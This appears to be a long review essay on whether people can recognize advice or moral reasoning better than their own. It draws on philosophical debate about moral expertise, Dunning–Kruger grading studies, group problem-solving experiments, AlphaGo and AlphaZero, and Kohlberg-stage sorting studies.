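A subject can also stop being subtle when someone invents a test for it. Nguyen gave number theory as a plausible example of a subtle subject because he couldn't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The proof checker Lean can now check any proof written in its language.

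Advice about life is only partly isolated from other subjects. Its facts and forecasts connect it to fields such as medicine and pension law, where novices can find good evidence about experts. Judgments about how to weigh values have no such connection, because no other field relies on anyone having made them correctly. A friend's knowledge of pension law therefore gives the woman little reason to trust that friend's view of what is worth giving up a pension for.

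### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can make use of moral experts, even if they exist. Moral experts don't need advice from other experts. Non-experts do, but they can't tell whether a supposed expert's advice or reasons are any good, which Cholbi called the credentials problem.

Nguyen replied that Cholbi had treated expertise as something people either have or lack. He argued that most people who seek moral advice know a fair amount about morality and want help with a particular question, and that experts make mistakes too. Nguyen, who has musical training, often asks other trained musicians which albums to buy. In one of his moral examples, a friend reaches the same conclusions as he does but much faster, so he could sensibly follow that friend in an emergency.

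In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argued that experts don't need to trust other experts, because they can check one another's judgments themselves. He treated the apparent exceptions as cases in which someone temporarily stops being an expert. For example, a lawyer in her own lawsuit should hire another lawyer because her personal stake makes her judgment less reliable than usual. This protects the claim, but it requires allowing that a person can be too close to a question to judge it well and still know enough to pick a good adviser. The woman is in much the same position. Cholbi also wrote that basic moral knowledge is widespread, since nearly everyone knows that there is something wrong with deceiving or injuring people. If so, complete moral novices are rare, and the credentials problem applies in full to very few people.

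The philosopher Sarah McGrath raised a related problem that is harder to escape. She pointed out that morality has no independent test of who judges well, "no analogue to an eye exam". Nguyen distinguished this from Cholbi's problem. Cholbi asked whether one person could find an adviser worth trusting, while McGrath was concerned with whether people who disagree could all accept the same method of identifying experts. With such a method, they could settle a dispute by asking the experts, but people with different values will choose different experts. Nguyen thought McGrath's problem insurmountable for cognitive islands. If he is right, the woman may be able to find a wise friend, but nobody could assemble a panel of wise judges whose authority everyone would accept.

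Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, says that lacking a clear way to identify moral experts doesn't show that there are none. That seems right, because people could be wise without anyone being able to prove it. But someone looking for advice needs to be able to find a wise person.

### Testing an adviser on shared ground

Nguyen's main reply to the credentials problem was that people can test an adviser on questions they can judge for themselves and then trust the adviser on others. In one of his examples, a man knows that he tends to misjudge what is racially offensive. His friend Jed has shown good moral sense on questions the man can judge, so when Jed says that the man's planned Halloween costume is insensitive, the man wears another one, although he doesn't see the problem.

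This threatens to limit people to advisers no better than themselves, because if the man tests Jed by how often they agree, every disagreement seems to count against Jed. But agreement can identify a better adviser. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the woman gets 80% of them right, and her mistakes are unrelated to her advisers'. She and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of questions. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, they will agree on 56%. So if she picks the adviser who agrees with her more often, she will usually choose the better one, who is also better than she is.

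The method fails if her own judgment is poor. If she gets half the questions right, she will agree with each adviser half the time and learn nothing about which is better. If she gets only 40% right, she will agree with the better adviser on 41% of questions and the worse one on 48%, so she will tend to choose the worse one. Nguyen called the result a *runaway echo chamber*. People with bad moral judgment choose advisers who share it, and the advisers make them more confident. This can happen to people who are honestly trying to check their views, because they check them with the same faulty judgment.

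Nguyen considered whether such people could escape by listening to everyone equally. He cited computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this helped only when confident people were more likely to be right. Without that assumption, the simulated groups spread whatever beliefs were most entrenched.

Even when a person has good judgment, the test favors advisers who think as she does, because an adviser who shares all her mistakes will always agree with her. The test also assumes that someone who is wise about the questions she can judge is wise about the ones she can't. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, argue that moral expertise typically has many strands and is limited to particular areas. A friend who is scrupulously honest and good at settling quarrels may still have poor judgment about how much children owe their parents. The reply therefore works for most people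 on questions close to the ones they can judge, and gets weaker as the questions become less familiar.

### Following an argument one could not have devised

Another reply is that a listener can follow reasons that an adviser supplies. Nguyen described an academic adviser named Scott who keeps challenging his student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually finds Scott's arguments better and changes his mind, so he can conclude that Scott knows more. A viewer can draw the same conclusion about a friend who points out details in a painting that the viewer had missed but can see once shown.

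Philosophers disagree about whether accepting advice after the adviser explains the reasons for it counts as trusting the adviser. Jones and Schroeter (2014) report an objection from Tobias Steinig, who holds that someone who passes on reasons is arguing or teaching, and that good teaching working is unremarkable. The distinction matters little for whether people can recognize advice wiser than their own. A woman who grasps a point only after her friend explains it has still recognized something she hadn't produced, and psychologists have tested how often people manage this. But Steinig's objection does show that this kind of recognition is limited to what the adviser can explain.

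A bad argument can also feel like a discovery. Nguyen gives the example of selfish people who read Ayn Rand, find their own views stated clearly and convincingly, and come to treat the books as holy writ. To such a reader, Rand seems much as Scott does to his student. One difference is that Scott's arguments go against what his student already thinks, while Rand's support what the selfish reader wanted to believe. An argument therefore deserves more weight when it moves people away from the view they wanted to hold. This test can still fail, because a clever adviser can talk someone out of a true belief they wanted to keep.

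### Seeing years later that advice was wise

People often say they understood their parents' advice only when they were older. If hindsight confirms advice the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction, an adviser could build up a track record even with advice that seemed wrong at the time.

But following advice can change what a person wants, whereas an eclipse doesn't change what people in Santa Fe mean by darkness. Suppose the woman moves in with her father, and ten years later she says the friend who told her to go was wise. She may have come to care more about family than about money during those years. If she had kept her job, another decade of independence might have had the opposite effect, and she would be praising the other friend instead. If following either letter would have led her to approve of it, her approval isn't evidence that one was wiser.

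Lohmar makes the best case for trusting later judgments. People who face a hard moral decision often gather facts, talk to others and check themselves for bias before they decide. They do this because they expect to judge better afterward, and Lohmar argues that they usually do. Looking back, they can often say what was wrong with their first reaction, for example that they had relied on poor information, favored their own interests or missed an important consideration. Because they can name the fault, Lohmar thinks it implausible that they are merely overconfident.

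Lohmar's example is someone who has prepared to make a decision, but the test of naming a fault is also useful for someone who has lived with the results for ten years. If the woman says, "I didn't realize that he would stop recognizing me by the third winter," she is naming a fact that her earlier self lacked and would have accepted as important, and the friend who warned her about it deserves credit. If she can only say that she sees things differently now, her values may have changed without her becoming wiser, since people who join a cult and people who leave one both see their former selves as naive.

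Memory also distorts people's judgment of advisers. They remember the warning that came true and forget several that didn't, so an adviser who warned against everything will eventually seem wise about something. An old letter from the adviser helps, because it records what the adviser predicted before anyone knew the result.

Her own hindsight will come too late for this decision, but she can use other people's. She could ask several people who left work to care for a parent, and several who didn't, what they had failed to foresee. Both groups may be glad of their choice, for the reason already given. But if people in both groups name the same surprise, such as how little their siblings helped, she can use it to judge which of her friends foresaw it.

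## Experiments on tasks with a known right answer

On a task with an answer key, psychologists can count how often people recognize a better answer than their own. In the best-known study of this kind, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people often need the same knowledge to recognize a right answer as to give one. For example, people who never learned a rule of grammar break it themselves and don't notice when others break it.

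### Grading a classmate's test

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 students a grammar test of 20 questions. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student could keep the underlined part or choose one of four rewordings. The bottom quarter got 9.2 questions right on average but believed they had got 12.9. They ranked their performance at the 61st percentile, when it was at the 10th.

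Four to six weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter came back to grade five classmates' tests, saying how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The researchers chose tests with the same average and spread as the whole class, and told the graders so. The correlation between a student's grades and the true scores (1 if the grades rise exactly in step with the scores, 0 if there is no relation) averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students' grades were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with about 1.8 for the top students.

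Each student then looked at their own test again and rated it a second time. The top students raised their estimates of their rank, because they had assumed their classmates knew as much as they did and could now see otherwise. The bottom students had just looked at several tests better than theirs, but they didn't lower their estimates. If anything, they raised them slightly.

The class averaged 13.3, so the weak graders were mostly judging tests better than their own. Their correlation of 0.37 suggests they had some ability to rank such tests. But Kruger and Dunning did not report separate results for tests better than the grader's own, and some of the correlation probably comes from the worst tests, which weak students could spot under either hypothesis.

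Dunning later studied how people judge excellent work. In a SmartPlanet interview, *Q&A*, he described giving people logic tests that other students had completed, with scores ranging from terrible to perfect. Nearly everybody could identify a student who got four questions out of 20 right, but on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help, so laziness probably wasn't the reason. Dunning's explanation is that people assume an answer different from their own is wrong.

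Suppose a grader gets 13 out of 20 questions right and uses their own answers as the answer key. A perfect test will match the key on exactly 13 questions, so it will get a mark of 13. If each question has five options and people's mistakes are unrelated, a test with four right answers will match the key, on average, on 2.6 questions that both got right and 1.4 that both got wrong, for a mark of 4. Dunning reported almost exactly these marks.

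This grader ranks people better than you would expect from the marks. A classmate with 16 right answers would get a mark of about 10.8, and the grader would rank the perfect test above this one about nine times in ten, even though both classmates know more than the grader does. The woman could pick the better of two advisers in the same way, by how often each agreed with her. But the grader will always mark the right answer wrong on the seven questions that the grader got wrong. A person can therefore often tell which of two advisers is better over many questions and still reject the better adviser's answer to a single question, such as whether the woman should leave her job.

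Real graders probably rank strong tests less reliably than this, since Dunning also said that people don't agree on who the top performers are. Dunning (2015) called this the "flawed evaluator" problem in *On Identifying Human Capital*. Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they miss the best people and ideas, and organizations fail to identify the best advice. He added that asking a crowd can make things worse when too few members recognize the best idea, because the majority will outvote them.

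### Does the statistical criticism apply?

Critics have attacked Kruger and Dunning's work for years, mainly over the finding that poor performers overrate themselves. If people's guesses about their rank are only loosely related to their real rank, then on average the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves and the highest scorers will underestimate themselves. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens even if poor performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. Kruger and Dunning discussed it in their paper but argued that it couldn't explain why the bottom students misjudged their rank by so much more than the top students.

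In 2006 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman suggested an explanation for that difference. They thought that people at every skill level are about equally bad at guessing their rank, and that everyone guesses higher on tasks that feel easy and lower on tasks that feel hard. If so, the best performers should seem to judge their rank well on easy tasks, and the worst performers should seem to do so on hard ones. Their results fit this explanation. The best and worst performers judged their rank about equally accurately on moderately difficult tasks, and the best performers were less accurate than the worst on harder ones.

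Dunning replied in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that correcting for regression with standard methods shrinks the effect only a little. But this dispute is about how people rate themselves, whereas in the grading task each student estimated how many questions somebody else had got right. The researchers compared those estimates with the true scores, so neither regression in self-ratings nor a general tendency to guess high can explain why the top students' grades followed the true scores more closely.

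The grading result rests on only 36 students who each graded five tests, and a correlation based on five tests is very imprecise. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The result is plausible mainly because we would expect people who know more grammar to be better at grading grammar tests.

Dunning also described a later analysis that separated people's ability to judge a performance from their ability to produce a good one. With the two separated, high performers were no better at judging than low performers. The critics took this as evidence against him. He thought it supported him, because in real life people judge answers using the same expertise that helps them produce good ones. If he is right, strong performers on such tests recognize right answers because they know them, not because they have a separate talent for judging.

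Kruger and Dunning did not think this applied to everything. A basketball coach may understand the game extremely well but be unable to dunk, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. In these cases, as in Leike's example of spectators who know which football team is winning, the producer needs a physical skill that the judge does not. Giving advice takes no physical skill, so it is closer to grammar than to basketball. But it does take imagination, and people may be able to judge an idea that would never have occurred to them.

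*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) gives some evidence that people can recognize valid criticisms they failed to think of themselves. It describes a study in which Dunning and Deanna Caputo asked psychology graduate students to criticize the methods of four studies. The students' ratings of their own performance did not account for the flaws they had missed. When the researchers told them about those flaws, they lowered their ratings of their skill at research methods, so they evidently accepted that the flaws were real. They did not lower their ratings of their skill at the methods they used in their own research.

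He also cited a study of first-year nursing students who watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. They noticed 92% of the glove errors their instructors saw, but only 15% of the swab errors. A single figure for a person's ability to judge wound care would not show this difference. The woman's ability to judge the letters is probably uneven in the same way.

### Rejecting bad answers and recognizing good ones

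In an October 2025 talk, published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning, 2026), Dunning described research still in progress. He and his colleagues showed people scientific headlines and asked whether they were true. One group might see a claim that pure alcohol has more calories than fat, while the other group saw the reverse. If people had no bias, the percentages answering "true" in the two groups should add up to 100%. They usually added up to much more, so people lean toward believing the claims they are shown.

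The researchers also gave people a science quiz. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. Dunning did not report how large the difference was. A likely reason for it is that one fact can be enough to refute a claim, while a claim that fits everything a person knows may still be false.

An earlier experiment, *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), found a similar pattern in groups. It compared groups of four with sets of four people working alone, all trying to infer a rule from evidence. The groups proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, but they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence didn't support. Here too, one contrary example can eliminate a wrong rule, while several wrong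 rules may fit every example seen so far.

If a test of advice includes many terrible replies, raters can score well on it without being able to tell a good reply from an excellent one.

### When one correct person convinces the group

Patrick Laughlin, who led the rule experiment and spent decades studying how groups solve problems, found that a group usually adopts the right answer to a mathematical or logical problem if even one member has it. He called this pattern "truth wins". One correct member does not have this influence on matters of judgment, such as how a government should negotiate with a hostile country. According to Reformed Journal's *Make Truth Great Again*, which applies Laughlin's ideas to public debate, majority opinion counts for more on such matters than the views of one or two experts.

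Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed in 1986 that truth wins when the answer is *demonstrable*, which requires four conditions. The group must agree on a system of rules, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information to find the answer. Members who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer to the others.

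The third condition means that a right answer prevails only among people who can recognize it. We therefore can't learn from the theory how far above their own level people can recognize an answer, but experiments can show how often the condition holds. The fourth condition explains why a good adviser who writes a short letter may persuade nobody. Even when both conditions hold, people may go along with a wrong answer for other reasons. Nate Meikle, a business researcher quoted in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), pointed out that people may want to please their boss more than they want to be right.

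Psychologists have often studied this question with a card puzzle that Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Kruger and Dunning used a version with four cards that show A, 7, B and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel must have an odd number on the other side. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

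Most people see that they must turn over the A, because an even number on the back would break the rule. They must also turn over the 4, because a vowel on the back would break it. The 7 is a tempting choice, but the rule doesn't require an odd number to have a vowel on the back, so nothing on the back of that card could break it. Nothing on the back of the B could break it either.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, cite a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which only 10% to 20% of people solved the standard version of the puzzle alone, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. If 15% of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five has about a 56% chance of including at least one who can. Even if every solver had convinced their group, that would probably not explain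 a success rate of 70% or more. Some groups must have worked out the answer when none of their members had it at the start.

### What a single argument can do

When people change their minds during a discussion, they may simply be following whoever sounds most confident. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier therefore gave people a written argument from an unnamed earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person was. In one experiment, people solved short number puzzles. In the best known of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

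In another puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

After answering, participants read an argument for the other answer and could change their minds. In one version, they read an argument for each answer.

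| What people read | Wrong at first, changed to the right answer | Right at first, changed to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 answers | 0 of 35 answers |
| Linda puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 people | 0 of 19 people |
| Linda puzzle, one opposing argument picked at random from several | 41 of 83 people | 0 of 20 people |
| Linda puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 people | 0 of 5 people |

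These people recognized an answer they had failed to produce, and most of them understood it. Of the 65 people who changed their minds about Linda in the second row, 62 could give a correct justification afterward. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that "it can't be determined" became the right answer, then showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. It persuaded only one of 26 people who had answered correctly. So the argument had persuaded people in the original puzzle because it was sound.

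The table also shows that more than half of the people with a wrong answer kept it after reading a correct argument of two or three lines. The last row is closest to what a rater does when comparing two replies. In that row, 26 of 55 people (47%) had the right answer after reading both arguments, including the five who were right from the start. That is far better than the 9% who solved the puzzle unaided, but if their final answers were treated as votes for the better argument, they would be no more accurate than coin tosses. These people had already committed to an answer, and people tend to favor their own answers, so raters who hadn't answered first might have done better.

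Face-to-face discussion worked better than reading. In the next experiment, 22% of students solved the Linda puzzle alone, and 63% got it right after discussing it in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in the analysis with at least one member who had solved it alone adopted the right answer, including five in which everyone else had agreed on the wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer even though no member had solved it alone. In a discussion, people can say what still bothers them, and the person who is right can reply. The woman could telephone the friend whose letter puzzles her.

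Among the people who were wrong about Linda, the more confident half were at least as likely to change their minds as the less confident half. Dunning told Nautilus he has found that experts who make a mistake are even more confident about it than novices are. If experts respond to arguments as these participants did, that confidence need not stop them from accepting a better argument. But the argument about Linda takes only a few seconds to follow, and Trouche and colleagues suspected that it worked by giving people a sudden insight before they could think of objections.

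### Where good arguments fail

Two differences may explain why so many people recognized the right answer here when Kruger and Dunning's weaker students did so badly. First, those students saw only the options their classmates had chosen, with no explanation of why a sentence needed "whom". Second, a person can't work out a rule of grammar from the sentence, whereas everybody who read the argument about Linda already understood what "married" and "looking at" meant. They had all the knowledge they needed but had failed to put it together.

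Kruger and Dunning found that teaching people the missing method can also help them judge their own answers. In their last experiment, 140 students tried ten card puzzles like Wason's. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 of them on average and believed they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes with a booklet on how to test the rules in these puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. All of them then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, those who had read the booklet judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. This gain doesn't show that judging answers is easier than producing them, because after reading the booklet the students could probably have solved the puzzles as well.

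Trouche and colleagues also tested 10-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. On two of them, groups adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 cases in which some member had it. On the third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells, they did so in only 8 of 13 cases, and the most confident child often persuaded the others of a wrong answer. The children who were right had good reasons, since they had added and subtracted each transaction in turn, but even a sound demonstration can fail to persuade listeners who find the wrong answer obvious.

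In an experiment by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, children even did worse after discussing a problem, which depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were wrong may have had the more sensible arguments, because none of the children had learned the concept they needed, and those who happened to be right couldn't have explained why.

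People's ability to recognize a better answer than their own seems to depend less on how far it is above their level than on whether they already have the concepts used in the argument for it. They can follow an argument that only a brilliant person would have thought of if every step uses familiar ideas, as Morphy's checkmate does. They may be unable to follow an ordinary argument that relies on one idea they lack. If that is right, a single recognition range for each rater and subject is too simple, and experiments measuring recognition should vary both the quality of the advice and the ideas needed to understand it.

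Expert disagreement causes another difficulty. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that on some probability problems that specialists had argued about for years, students found arguments for the standard answer no more convincing than arguments against it. The woman's question is much closer to these problems than to the puzzle about Linda. There is no agreed way to weigh her values, so Laughlin's first condition isn't met, and neither friend can demonstrate the answer even if one of them has it.

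### Advice from the best players

In these experiments people judged answers, but researchers can sometimes also measure the effects of advice. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, did this in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. Most of them played Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to form words from adjacent letters on a four-by-four board. The researchers measured the quality of advice by how much a player's score improved after the player read it.

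*Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a set of experiments with a game. When over 1,000 players were asked whose advice they would like, most chose the best performers. Then 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated it. The best performers thought they had given the best advice. Another 2,085 people played one round and then five more, and some of them read advice from a randomly chosen adviser after the first round. Those who got advice improved, but the best performers' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A study of darts found much the same.

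The people who received the best performers' advice still believed it had helped them more, even though they were told nothing about who wrote it. To find out why, two research assistants scored each piece of advice on seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and practical it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, and it didn't predict how much they improved. The best performers had written more suggestions, which is apparently why readers thought their advice was more helpful.

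The readers saw a difference in quality where there was none, which is a different failure from overlooking a perfect test. Trying the advice for five rounds didn't correct them. People can see that their score has risen, but not what it would have been with someone else's advice. Economists would call such advice a credence good, and it is surprising to find one in a game that lasts a few minutes.

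The study also shows that performing well and giving good advice are different skills. Levari and his colleagues suggest that a strong player may do the most important things without thinking and so never mention them. An experiment that used players' own scores to measure how wise their advice was would therefore have been wrong. For the same reason, a successful person's career advice may be no better than anyone else's.

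*Top performers don't always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) describes limits to these results. The study concerned advice on how to do something. An investor who can't teach others to invest may still be worth listening to on what to buy, and the woman wants this second kind of advice. Players also had only a few minutes to use the advice they read. With more time, a longer list of suggestions might have been more valuable.

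### Moves stronger than any human's

Board games allow a test with advisers that are clearly better than every human. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind's program, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move pressed down on one of Lee's stones from the fifth line. Players had long regarded this as a mistake, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the fourth line. One of the English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

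AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant. But the win is weak evidence that this one move, out of the hundred or so AlphaGo played, was good, especially as AlphaGo won three of the other four games without a move as famous. Its victories showed that it was the better player, so experts had reason to study a move they would have dismissed from a student. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo and then spent months helping to test it, was among the first to admire the move, though he too initially found it strange.

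The fourth game shows that winning can mislead people about how good a move was. Lee won it after his 78th move, which another top player described as divine. AlphaGo had not predicted the move and replied badly. Experts were right that the move was hard to foresee but wrong to think it was sound. They needed later analysis with stronger programs to learn that the right reply would have defeated it.

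Go and chess players now routinely check moves with a program called an engine, which estimates each side's chance of winning after every possible move. Players can then learn that a move is good even if they can't see why. They have good reason to trust the engine over their own judgment, because engines have beaten the best humans and one another in a great many games. In Goldman's terms, an engine has an excellent track record that any novice can read, which no adviser on family decisions has.

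Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether the best players could also learn to find such moves. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished positions where it chose one kind of plan from positions where it didn't. They called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it seemed rare in human play and if teaching it to a weaker version of AlphaZero helped that version choose better moves in new positions.

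They then recruited four of the world's leading chess grandmasters. Each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a few concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero chose in those positions and the lines of play it had considered. Afterwards, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on these than on the first set, though some of AlphaZero's ideas seemed unnatural to them.

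This suggests that training can extend the range of even the strongest players, but four people are too few to show by how much, and some of the gain may have come from practice. A grandmaster's move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it, so the grandmasters had learned to predict a player stronger than themselves. Their scores would have improved just as much if AlphaZero's unusual preferences had been harmless habits that did not help it win.

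## Experiments on ranking moral reasoning above one's own

Psychologists have no objective way to score advice about how to live, but Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning improves in a fixed order as people develop. If he was right, researchers can use that order to test whether people correctly rank reasoning above their own level.

*Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) explains that Kohlberg's theory extended Jean Piaget's work on how children's thinking develops. Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages. In one dilemma, Heinz's wife will die without a drug he can't afford. A person at stage 1 might say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he would go to prison. Someone at stage 3 might say that any loving husband would steal it, and someone at stage 4 that society depends on people obeying the law. Someone at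 stage 5 might say that laws exist to protect things like life and can be overridden when they fail to.

Kohlberg scored only the reasons people gave. A person could give stage 5 reasons for stealing the drug or for not stealing it. Stage theories like his long dominated the study of moral development, according to Lapsley and Narvaez's *Moral Psychology at the Crossroads*.

### Preferring reasons one can't restate

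In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg found that people rated higher-stage arguments as better and more convincing than lower-stage ones. *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) cites this result and a 1972 experiment in which stage 5 arguments influenced children at stage 4 more than stage 3 arguments did.

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, describe the general pattern in such experiments. People preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately put statements into their own words only up to one stage above their own. In 1984 Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Susan Bichard objected that earlier studies had left out some stages and had not checked whether people simply liked more complicated language. They had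 people compare statements from five stages in pairs, and found the same pattern after allowing for the difficulty of the language.

These preferences fit the hypothesis that judging is easier than producing. If judging were as hard as producing, a person at stage 3 would have no reason to prefer stage 4 reasoning to stage 3 reasoning. But the paraphrasing results raise doubt, because someone who likes a stage 5 statement without being able to say what it means may like it for reasons unrelated to the argument. Paraphrasing is itself a form of producing, though, so people may understand somewhat more than they can restate.

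How far above their own level people seem to recognize moral reasoning also depends on how researchers measure that level. Kohlberg interviewed people and scored what they said. Rest later developed the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice alternative in which people rate the importance of listed considerations. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, argue that interviews credit people only with what they can put into words. They compare this to trying to recall a telephone number from ten years ago, which is harder than picking it from a list of five. Researchers rarely find stage 5 reasoning in interviews in any country, but they find it more often with the multiple-choice test.

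The comparison is imperfect because the person once knew the number, whereas someone getting wise advice may never have had the thought before. But it shows a weakness in the early studies. A person who gives stage 3 answers in an interview may already think partly in stage 4 terms. Her preference for stage 4 reasoning would then show only that she recognizes her own best thinking when someone else puts it into words, not that she recognizes thinking wiser than she could have produced.

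### Sorting statements from simplistic to wise

Boom and his colleagues asked raters directly which reasoning was wiser. They gave each of 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students three sets of nine short statements. One set gave reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, another gave reasons for stealing it, and the third concerned a promise. Each set had one statement for each of stages 1 to 5 and one for each of the four steps in between, such as stage 2/3.

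The researchers adapted the statements from Kohlberg's scoring manual, whose examples came from real interviews. All nine statements in a set supported the same action, so raters could compare the reasons without comparing the conclusions. The researchers asked raters to sort the statements from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. They avoided asking which statement was the most moral because the Dutch word for "moral" makes students think of old-fashioned rules.

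For each rater, the researchers calculated the correlation between the rater's order and Kohlberg's.

| Raters | Number | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Order clear up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | 0.59 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | 0.53 | Stage 4 |
| Russian pupils, grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | 0.42 | Stage 3 |
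| Russian pupils, grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | 0.34 | Stage 3 |

If raters' errors are random and equally large at every stage, a correlation of 0.59 means a rater put about 73% of all pairs of statements in Kohlberg's order, and 0.34 means about 63%. Both are clearly better than guessing. But many of these pairs were easy, such as a stage 1 statement and a stage 4 statement, so they can't be used to measure a rater's range.

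The last column of the table is therefore more informative. The researchers used a statistical method that places stages farther apart on a line the more consistently raters distinguished them. For the university students, the positions of the full stages rose steadily up to stage 4 but did not change significantly from stage 4 to stage 5. For the pupils, they rose only up to stage 3. The younger pupils ranked statements above stage 3 practically at random relative to one another, though they still tended to put them above the lowest ones.

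The researchers had predicted this pattern from Piaget's account of development, in which people move to a new stage partly by noticing what was wrong with their old way of thinking, so they can later criticize it in others. Someone who used to think that the right thing to do is whatever one's family and friends approve of, and then realized that other families and friends approve of different things, will recognize the weakness when someone else makes the same argument. People have had no such experience with stages they haven't reached. Similarly, in Dunning's headline study, knowledge mainly helped people reject false claims.

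### How short the range is

The researchers also gave most of the raters a separate test of moral reasoning and grouped them by score. The average correlation with Kohlberg's order was 0.33 for the 45 people who scored around stage 2/3, 0.48 for the 234 around stage 3 and 0.62 for the 163 around stage 3/4. Each higher group kept the order clear further up the stages, and began to separate the statements better than the group below it at about the point where that lower group's own stage ended.

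These results suggest that the recognition range, or how far above their own level people can still pick the better answer, is short for moral reasoning. The 1998 students averaged 325 on the test, where 300 is stage 3 and 400 is stage 4, and their ranking was clear up to stage 4, which would make their range about three-quarters of a stage. The younger pupils averaged 285 and their ranking was clear up to stage 3, a range of less than a quarter of a stage. The students' true range may be shorter, because the test contained no statements above stage 4 and may have underestimated the best of them.

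The raters' scores on this test correlated 0.51 with how well they sorted the statements. This figure comes from 447 people, because the 1999 students did not take the test. Part of the correlation reflects differences in country, schooling and age between the Dutch students and the Russian teenagers. Within a single group the correlation was lower, at 0.42 for the 1998 students and 0.33 for the younger pupils.

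The test has a more serious limitation for comparing recognizing with producing, which is that nobody had to produce a reason. It offered people four answers to each question and asked which came closest to what they would say, so both tasks measured how people judge statements somebody else had written. The range of less than one stage is therefore measured from what the raters chose for themselves. If Rest is right that people choose better reasons than they can produce, the range would be longer if measured from what they could have written. That may be partly why the earlier studies, which relied on interviews, found that people preferred reasoning well above their own stage.

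Individual raters were also inconsistent. Only 2 of the 749 ranked the stages in the same order in all three sets. This is a strict test, because nine statements can be put in 362,880 different orders and a single swap in one set is enough to fail it. Still, the inconsistency means that one person's ranking of a handful of statements is a poor guide to which is wiser, even when all of them are within that person's reach.

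Using more raters helps with this kind of error up to a point. When several hundred students sorted the statements, their random mistakes largely cancelled out, and the order of the lower stages became very clear. The two groups of Dutch students gave almost the same results, a year apart. But if raters are only guessing whether a stage 4 or a stage 5 statement is wiser, about half will prefer each, and the two will get nearly the same average rank. Adding another thousand raters will only bring the averages closer together, since pooling helps only where each rater does slightly better than chance.

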